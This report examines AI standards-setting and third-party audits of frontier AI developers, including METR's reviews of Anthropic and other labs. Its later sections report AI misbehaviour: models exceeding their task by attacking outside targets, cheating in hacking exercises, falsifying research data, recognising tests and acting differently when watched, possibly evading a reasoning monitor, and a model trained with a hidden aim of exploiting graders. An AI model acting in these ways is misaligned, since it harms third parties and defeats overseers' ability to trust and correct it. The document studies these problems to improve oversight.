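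Their proposal depends on a distinction between standards and specifications. A manufacturer can build and test a shipping container from a standard that gives its dimensions and required performance. An AI standard might require a developer to test for bias before release, but somebody would still have to specify the test's questions, scoring and software. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, already produces benchmarks that could serve as these specifications.

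Roberts and Ziosi consider two alternatives: new organisations could replace ISO, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for internet standards, or ISO could try to work faster. The internet standards were compatibility standards, which companies had their own reasons to adopt, whereas good AI safety standards need more outside pressure. If ISO worked faster, it would risk weakening the consensus that gives its standards authority, and it would probably still be slower than the new organisations.

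Dividing the work between formal standards and separately written tests is sensible, but it has a drawback that its proponents underplay. If a formal standard only requires "a recognised test", the organisation that writes the test decides how demanding the standard is. One organisation that could write these tests is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and which publishes technical reports on managing severe risks. Its members know more than almost anyone about testing frontier models, but they would be writing tests that they themselves have to pass.

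Government bodies help develop technical standards for frontier AI. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, evaluates models and develops voluntary guidance on testing them. NIST has also started piloting "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it prepares with a wide range of contributors and feeds into the formal standards process. In China, TC260 published a second version of its AI safety governance framework in September 2025. The framework gives guidance on misuse for weapons and loss of human control but sets no pass/fail thresholds for them. At the time of Roberts and Ziosi's study, government institutes had weak links with the formal standards bodies, whereas MLCommons already had an official liaison with the ISO/IEC committee.

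### A standard for dangerous-capability tests

Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that bias is representative of other problems. A harder case is a standard for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

A committee could already write much of a standard for testing frontier models. The standard would require the developer to record which version of the model it tested, which tools the model could use, how many attempts it had, and whether its safeguards were switched on. The developer would have to test the model before using it widely inside the company, before releasing it publicly, and again after any major change. It would also have to keep the raw results and state who ran the test and who paid for it. The committee could write these requirements without agreeing on how dangerous the model is. They would also give auditors a record of how the developer ran each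 test, which outsiders now rarely have.

Standards for frontier AI do not yet have workable clauses for turning a test score into a decision. A virology exam is easy to mark, but nobody has settled how a given score translates into a greater chance of a real attack. Studies that compare novices working with and without the model come closer to measuring that risk, but they are slow and have to stop well short of a weapon. Testers also have no agreed standard for how hard they must try to draw out a model's abilities. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers used poor prompts, or that the model detected the test and performed below its ability.

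Standards are also harder to write when test questions need to stay secret. The checklist that the European Commission uses to review standards calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A laboratory could not repeat a biology test from the standard alone if the committee kept the questions secret, but if the committee published them, developers could train on them and attackers might learn from them. One solution would be to publish the procedure and let a government institute hold the questions.

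Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to set the limit for passing a test. A limit strict enough to stop nearly all help with pathogens might also stop a good deal of vaccine research. A first standard should therefore cover only how developers run and report their tests. The limit should be set in a specification or by a regulator, so that it can be changed quickly.

### The European route

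The European Union has gone furthest in giving AI standards legal force. Since 1985, it has often limited its product laws to essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. The main ones for AI are CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, which set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

The procedure has several steps:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements their standards should cover.
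2. Experts appointed by national standards bodies write the drafts. Commission officials attend as observers, seven of them in the case of JTC 21, but do not write or vote.
3. A draft goes to public enquiry, where outsiders can comment through their national body, and normally then to a formal vote.
4. The Commission reviews the published standard. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

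Citation creates what EU law calls a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that authorities must treat a system that complies with the cited standard as meeting the corresponding legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. Companies may comply in another way, but they must then show for themselves that they meet the requirements. EU courts treat cited standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

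The Commission made its first request for AI standards in May 2023 and amended it in 2025, after the Act became law. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Progress was slow from the beginning. In 2024 the JRC, the Commission's research centre, reported that experts had often struggled to agree even on which standards to write and what they should cover. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their scope, level of detail and how they fitted together.

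In April 2025, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025), from the European trade union confederation ETUC, predicted that drafts would reach public consultation one after another that summer, but warned of delays. The draft on quality management came out for comment in Britain on 30 October. By then, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) had announced emergency measures. A small drafting group would finish six of the most delayed texts, and a standard could skip the formal vote if its public enquiry went well, with the committee saving the comments for the next edition. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought the changes could undermine consensus.

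| Date | What happened, or should happen |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| April 2025 | The original deadline for the standards passes |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC set a new target, the last quarter of 2026 |
| July 2026 | They publish the first standard, on quality management |
| August 2026 | The original start date for most high-risk duties |
| December 2027 | New start date for certain high-risk systems |
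| August 2028 | New start date for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

An amendment to the Act set the two final dates, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. Lawmakers could have kept the old date and left companies to work out compliance for themselves. The Commission could also have written its own "common specifications", which the Act permits, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so. Europe relied on private committees to supply the details of the law, and in practice their delays affected when it would apply.

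The first standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that ISO/IEC 42001 could not provide. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life cycle. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as in force from 14 October 2026. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal, which the standards bodies expected later in the year. The next standard was to cover risk management. At the end of July, the other areas in the request had no published standard, with five months left to meet the revised target.

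A larger gap for frontier AI is that these standards cover high-risk uses such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Developers of general-purpose models follow a separate code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of conformity. Europe could therefore finish all its planned standards without having one for dangerous-capability tests.

### The charges against standards bodies

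Writing standards can be slow even if committees follow their defenders' sensible suggestion to write lasting rules for processes and leave fast-changing tests to others. EN 18286 is a management standard, the type that should suit these committees best, and it took more than three years from the Commission's first request. AI standards take so long partly because the committees are open to newcomers. Some experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed complained that newcomers kept reopening questions a committee had nearly settled. Faster procedures would help, but they would also give outsiders less time to object.

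The evidence on industry dominance is contradictory. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory accused technology companies of writing their own rules. According to the summary *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, the group found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. The European Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Whether industry dominates may depend on who counts as independent, which outsiders cannot check because the committee's membership list does not give professional affiliations.

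The imbalance between companies and civil society is also larger than participant counts suggest. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that well-paid corporate specialists spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Large companies can also place staff on several national committees and so influence several countries' votes. Groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment may join any JTC 21 working group as experts, but they are only observers in the full committee. The EU helps fund these groups, giving the consumer body ANEC about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work and the trade union confederation €366,000.

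The Commission replies that the work needs industry's technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the result. That justifies giving industry a large role, but not keeping the proceedings private. Agendas and minutes are not open to the public. Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of finished standards to be meaningful, but she urged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

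Roberts and Ziosi heard that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the formal standards committees. Older technology firms have long experience on these committees, while the newer ones prefer faster forums. A standard for frontier models might therefore reflect the interests of large companies but lack the knowledge of those that build the models.

The most serious criticism is that committees should not make value judgements. Americans sometimes test hiring for discrimination with the four-fifths rule, which raises a warning if a protected group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said that a system built to a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. The committee could agree on ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias, because it treats bias as a kind of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness,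 leaving readers to decide what is fair.

In principle, elected governments should make the value judgements and standards committees should work out how to apply them. The AI Act follows this division only loosely, since phrases such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" leave much for engineers to decide. The European Parliament and member states can object to a standard once the Commission has cited it, but by then companies may have built their systems around it. The division could be clearer for dangerous capabilities. Legislators, or a regulator answerable to them, would decide how much risk is acceptable, and a committee would specify how to measure it.

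## How an audit of a frontier AI developer works

Because standards for frontier AI are incomplete, auditors have to take many of their criteria from the companies they audit. Auditors also have no settled procedure. Brundage and colleagues published a detailed design for audits in January 2026, though several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain from more auditing. Much of the public record of practice comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and assessed several leading developers in 2026. None of its assessments was a complete audit, but together they cover most of the steps.

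### Scope

An audit starts with an agreement on what the auditors will examine. Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to cover deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an agent pursuing the wrong goal; information security, including theft of the model; and wider social effects, such as addiction to AI. A single audit can focus on one of these areas if other audits cover the rest.

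Unlike a laboratory that certifies coffee pots, an auditor of an AI developer has to look at more than the products on sale, because developers use their models internally before selling them and never sell some of them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that one of the most useful dates METR obtained from Anthropic was the day a model became available to most employees. From then on, the model can help write code and run experiments for its successor, and its mistakes or sabotage can do harm long before any public release.

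An audit should cover information security, because a thief who copies a model's parameters can remove its safeguards. It should also cover decision-making, because a bad test result helps protect people only if the company acts on it. An auditor might read the minutes of the meeting where the company approved a release and check whether the people who ran the safety tests attended. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", such as drawing conclusions about the whole company from tests of a model in isolation.

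### Criteria and compliance reviews

Auditors then need criteria for judging the company. Brundage and colleagues list regulations, industry best practice and the company's own policies. For severe risks, the most specific of these is often the company's published safety framework, which describes the dangers the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk.

A compliance review is an outside check of whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) predicts that such reviews will make companies keep their promises more reliably and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also bring extra costs, security risks and some damage to reputations. For each practical choice, including who should do the review, what information the reviewer should use and how much to publish, the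 paper offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option.

Suppose a company commits in its framework to testing whether each model can help with biological weapons before most staff can use it. The reviewer would compare the date of the test with the date on which staff gained access, and check for a record of who approved it. This work is manageable and does not require the reviewer to decide how dangerous the model is. However, a company that commits to very little in its framework would pass easily.

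Some promises are also hard to check with a yes-or-no answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Cotra's more basic objection, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, therefore thinks that outsiders should act more like scientists for now, forming their own hypotheses about the danger and finding ways to test them. Compliance reviews are still worth having because they can show that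 a company is breaking its clear promises, which would make it unlikely to be keeping its vague ones.

### Evidence, findings and the company's reply

Auditors gather evidence by testing models, reading records and interviewing staff. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be able to choose their own measures, not only confirm results from tests the company picked. Interviews help because records can be ambiguous. For example, a fall in security alerts might mean that AI agents are behaving better or that someone has switched off a detector.

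A company's claim can be true even if the evidence it offers is poor, so auditors have to judge the two separately. METR (2026) did this in May, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

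The company then has a chance to correct factual errors, ideally without influencing the conclusions. After METR's review, Anthropic planned changes to its report, and METR wrote a second review that took them into account. METR published both reviews and recommended the first, which covered the report as originally submitted. This was sensible, because if auditors publish only their verdict on the corrected version, a company can submit weak work and let the auditors improve it without the public finding out.

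Publication is harder when the evidence is confidential. In its update to the review, METR says that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public material, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full text.

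Follow-up matters more for AI than for most products because AI systems change quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. For instance, a safety finding that assumes an agent has no internet access would lapse the day the company connected the agent to the internet. They would review slow-moving matters such as safety culture periodically, monitor fast-changing ones automatically, and start a new review after a major release or a serious incident. METR has investigated one such incident, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to Cotra, METR's report explained the methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code.

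### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They range from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors.

| Level | Access and evidence | What the audit can justify | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
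| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A fuller view of risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Broader evidence, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Stronger conclusions about the company's systems, organisation and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough independent evidence to expose deception | Confidence that the company is not deceiving the auditors about anything important | Not yet feasible |

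A longer audit does not by itself provide a higher level of assurance, because auditors could spend a year reading documents chosen by the company and still have to take its word for most things.

At the top level, auditors must rule out deception by the company, which might show them a tamer copy of its model or train another in a data centre it had not mentioned. They would need their own way to establish which model is running and what the company is using its chips for. Rival states might want this degree of assurance from each other, but nobody can yet provide it. Brundage and colleagues recommend funding research on the missing methods and starting pilots at the leading companies.

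### From queries to weights

How thoroughly auditors can examine a model depends on their access to it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes three broad levels of access. The report comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, and 39 experts took part, some of them from AI companies.

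With black-box access, auditors send queries to the model and see only its outputs. They can count how often it gives dangerous advice, but they may not know why it refuses.

Grey-box access lets auditors see some of what happens inside a model. They might get the scores the model assigns to each possible next word, or its activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. These can show, for example, that a model came close to answering a question it refused.

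White-box access includes the model's weights (its trained parameters), architecture, training data and developer documentation. Auditors can then retrain a copy to remove its refusals, which gives a better idea of what a thief could do with the model. Full access can also help other people check the auditors' work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said reproducing a test may require the weights. She added that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, called a "harness", since a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

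These levels describe access to the model, but an audit of a whole company also requires access to its people and records. An auditor who had only the weights would learn little about who approves releases.

Every increase in access gives someone another opportunity to steal or leak something. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities elsewhere
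- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen passwords or keys
- access that continues after the work has ended

The security risks of an audit can be rated for each of six types of access, from simple queries to the computing infrastructure, and matched with technical, procedural and contractual controls. Most of the principles are standard in computer security, such as giving auditors only the access they need, for only as long as they need it, and planning on the assumption that an attacker will get in somewhere.

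Evaluators attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March someone stole a key to its account for publicly available models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers searched its systems for weaknesses and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. It already had strict confidentiality rules, which METR (2026) describes in an account of its measures as having six levels of sensitivity. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

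Hurel and colleagues describe a stalemate in which developers limit access because they fear leaks, and evaluators then know too little to do their job well. Working on the company's premises and computers solves part of this problem, because the model weights never have to leave. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and having an AI system summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. Using an AI summariser carries a risk, because the auditors would have to trust a system that the company might have built.

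### One month at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment covered AI agents that the companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was progressing.

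METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

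The four companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. They had other kinds of influence:

- A company could leave the pilot without anyone announcing it, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- It could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.
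- METR admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the process. It did not often push back on redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

METR stands by its conclusions, and its frankness about these compromises makes those conclusions easier to believe. But letting companies withdraw silently is a serious flaw. If a company can withdraw when the findings look bad, the published results may be reassuring only because the bad ones are missing. The public should at least learn which companies started an assessment and did not finish it.

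### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A longer assessment in the autumn dealt with the narrower question of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

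According to Brinsa, the access was better than METR had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. It relied on records and on researchers who could explain them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks that are easy to specify. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

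METR also checked interviews and records against each other. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for computing power to run them, and the experiments may not lead to a better model.

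Little of this uncertainty reached the public. AP (2026) summarized the analysis as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. The confidential version gave a central estimate only slightly below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it was more reassuring than the private report justified, and only someone with access to both versions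 could have noticed the difference.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic used this right to withhold from the public a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential information could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

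Anthropic's reason is a serious one, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would intensify the race that worries many supporters of audits. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason, and readers could not tell the difference. According to Cotra, when evaluators publish verdicts without evidence, competitors cannot copy safety methods that work, outside scientists cannot contribute much, and nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. A regulator with the full report could at least check whether each redaction was justified, though this would not help the scientists.

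The assessors' depth of access looks closer to assurance level AAL-2 than to AAL-1. But the assessment was much narrower than AAL-2 requires, because it covered one question rather than the company's risks as a whole.

### Evaluators with company laptops

In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic. He wanted them to check that the company was following its safety practices and keeping its commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess the training process as well as finished models. An evaluator present during training might notice a problem while it is still easy to fix, rather than seeing only the finished model just before release.

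Within days, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

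On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. The update says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues.

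The publication terms are better than those of METR's earlier reviews. METR will publish its assessments without Anthropic having a veto. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, but it may not reveal what was removed.

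| METR's work | What METR could see | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February–March 2026 | Leading internal models, their raw reasoning and other non-public information | No approval of the final report, but companies could leave silently or redact non-public information about themselves |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
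| Assessment of faster research at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Private report, internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Employee-like access | No veto; redactions only in categories defined in advance |

METR's October and November reports came out after the announcement, but they are not a test of the new terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic had engaged them earlier and still had the right to block publication. It did not use that right or redact anything. In the November assessment of research speed, however, Anthropic used a far broader right to redact than the one it had described in October.

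The new terms still leave Anthropic to decide whether something falls into a protected category. A category such as model architecture can be interpreted narrowly or broadly, and readers may need details of how a company builds its models to judge how fast it is progressing. METR's right to object in public is therefore useful, but it would be more useful if an independent person could settle the dispute.

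Embedding also increases the risk of capture, in which evaluators gradually adopt the outlook of the company they are supposed to check. METR already admitted to some restraint after a one-month pilot. Its employees now work in Anthropic's offices every day and may find it harder to write something that would upset the people whose help they need. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners in large banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can send its evaluators away. Rotating the staff and having METR colleagues who work elsewhere review their conclusions would help.

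So far, the plan for embedded evaluators depends mainly on the company's goodwill. In November, Amodei proposed making them part of federal law. Anthropic also aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support them, including their funding, access and independence. Governments could probably help most by giving evaluators a legal right to see what they ask for, because a company that can refuse individual requests can keep them away from a problem without redacting anything.

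## What an audit can and cannot detect

Even an auditor who works on site at the company and may read everything will answer some questions much more confidently than others. People who rely on an audit may want to know whether the company did what it said, whether its model can do something dangerous, or whether the model will behave well in use.

Auditors can check the company's own conduct most easily, because it has already happened and usually leaves records. Those records can be incomplete or false, but auditors can compare them with each other and with what employees remember.

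Dangerous abilities are harder to assess because a positive result proves much more than a negative one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Weak testing is unlikely to produce such a finding, but it could easily lead to the conclusion that a model lacks this ability. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

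Good behaviour in use is the hardest thing for an audit to establish, because the auditor has to predict it. It depends on what people ask the model to do, what tools they give it and what it encounters while working, and there are far more combinations than anyone can test. The worst behaviour may also be very rare, so tests could miss it.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose auditors test a model in *n* independent trials and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%. For small rates, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

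After 3,000 trials without a failure, auditors can be about 95% confident that the model fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show that. If people use the model a million times a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that it fails no more than once a day, the auditors would need about three million trials without a failure. Even one failure a day, which might be acceptable for a rude reply, would be too many for a serious cyberattack.

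Developers can test models on a large scale by replaying past work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged 34 actions as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would not expect them and would strongly object. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 73. At Astra's rate of about 1 in 1,600, a million tasks a day would produce roughly 630 serious flags daily. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users.

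The monitor judged the models partly by reading their reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

### When tests differ from real use

The upper bound given by the 3/*n* rule holds only for the conditions tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 in 10,000 for its falsification rate under those instructions. Without the explanation, a small change in wording, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, about eleven times the bound.

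The results of two tests of Astra's behavior in difficult hacking exercises differed even more. In OpenAI's test, the model could cheat by attacking a system outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did, although OpenAI cautioned that this was limited evidence about other tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a different simulation in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. An auditor who had only repeated OpenAI's test would have missed these attacks, which is a good reason to let auditors design their own tests.

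The rule also assumes that failures are independent. AI agents can influence one another, so one agent's misbehaviour may spread to hundreds, and testing each agent alone gives no estimate of how often this will happen. A low average failure rate also gives little idea of how long malicious users will have to search for inputs that make a model fail.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested, makes it harder to infer real behaviour from test results. The problem has been obvious since at least 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied "I think you're testing me" during a "somewhat clumsy" test for political flattery.

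Apollo measured how often Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. At the second-highest reasoning setting Apollo reported, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Because Astra so often showed awareness of testing and Apollo had only three days for its work, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

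More realistic tests reduce the problem. In OpenAI's replay of its employees' tasks, Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model did so, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out cases where a model recognized a test without saying so. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 found that evaluation awareness was significant and "not always verbalized".

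Awareness can also make a test exaggerate the danger, if a model attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be simulated. In the UK institute's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes that revealed the simulation. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their task.

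Models can also react to who they think the user is. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026), a study from the nonprofit lab Transluce, gave Claude models identical tasks and changed only the apparent user. It used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, other celebrities, and ordinary Americans. The models had to predict how they would act in ethical dilemmas, estimate their chances of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to borderline requests.

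The average differences were small but statistically clear. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident than with ordinary users that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. Some people had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it was 5 points less confident in its own conduct and 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, also produced one of the largest shifts.

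Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. The models' confidence was lower with Askell in 22 cases, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The user's identity appeared in 64% of the reasoning traces from GLM-4.6, an older model, but in under 3% of those from the latest GPT and Claude models, whose behaviour still changed. Auditors who rely on reading a model's reasoning would usually miss the effect.

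The study shows that a test with an invented user may not predict how a model will treat a real one, particularly if that person is famous in AI. The shifts went in several directions, and the researchers saw no obvious harm in the narrow set of tasks they tried, so the study doesn't show that models behave well for auditors and badly for everyone else.

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need samples of what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors need simulations to explore dangers that have not yet occurred, and samples of real use to check whether the simulations were realistic.

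### Looking for a planted flaw

Researchers can measure auditors' skill by hiding a flaw in a model and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers led by Anthropic trained a model to secretly do whatever it believed would score well with the automated graders used in training, including exploiting their errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim.

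Three of the four teams found the flaw. They had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included searching the data, provoking odd behaviour and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth team could only query the model and didn't find the flaw. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate for audits, but the result strongly suggests that deep access matters. The task was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the flaw had been planted. Real auditors don't know whether a flaw exists, so it is harder for them to decide when to stop looking.

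In later experiments, AI agents did the searching. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that its investigating agent found the same hidden aim in about 13% of attempts, and that combining the results of many attempts raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the test to 56 models, covering 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help an AI investigator much when it had to decide how to use them.

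### The Hugging Face breach

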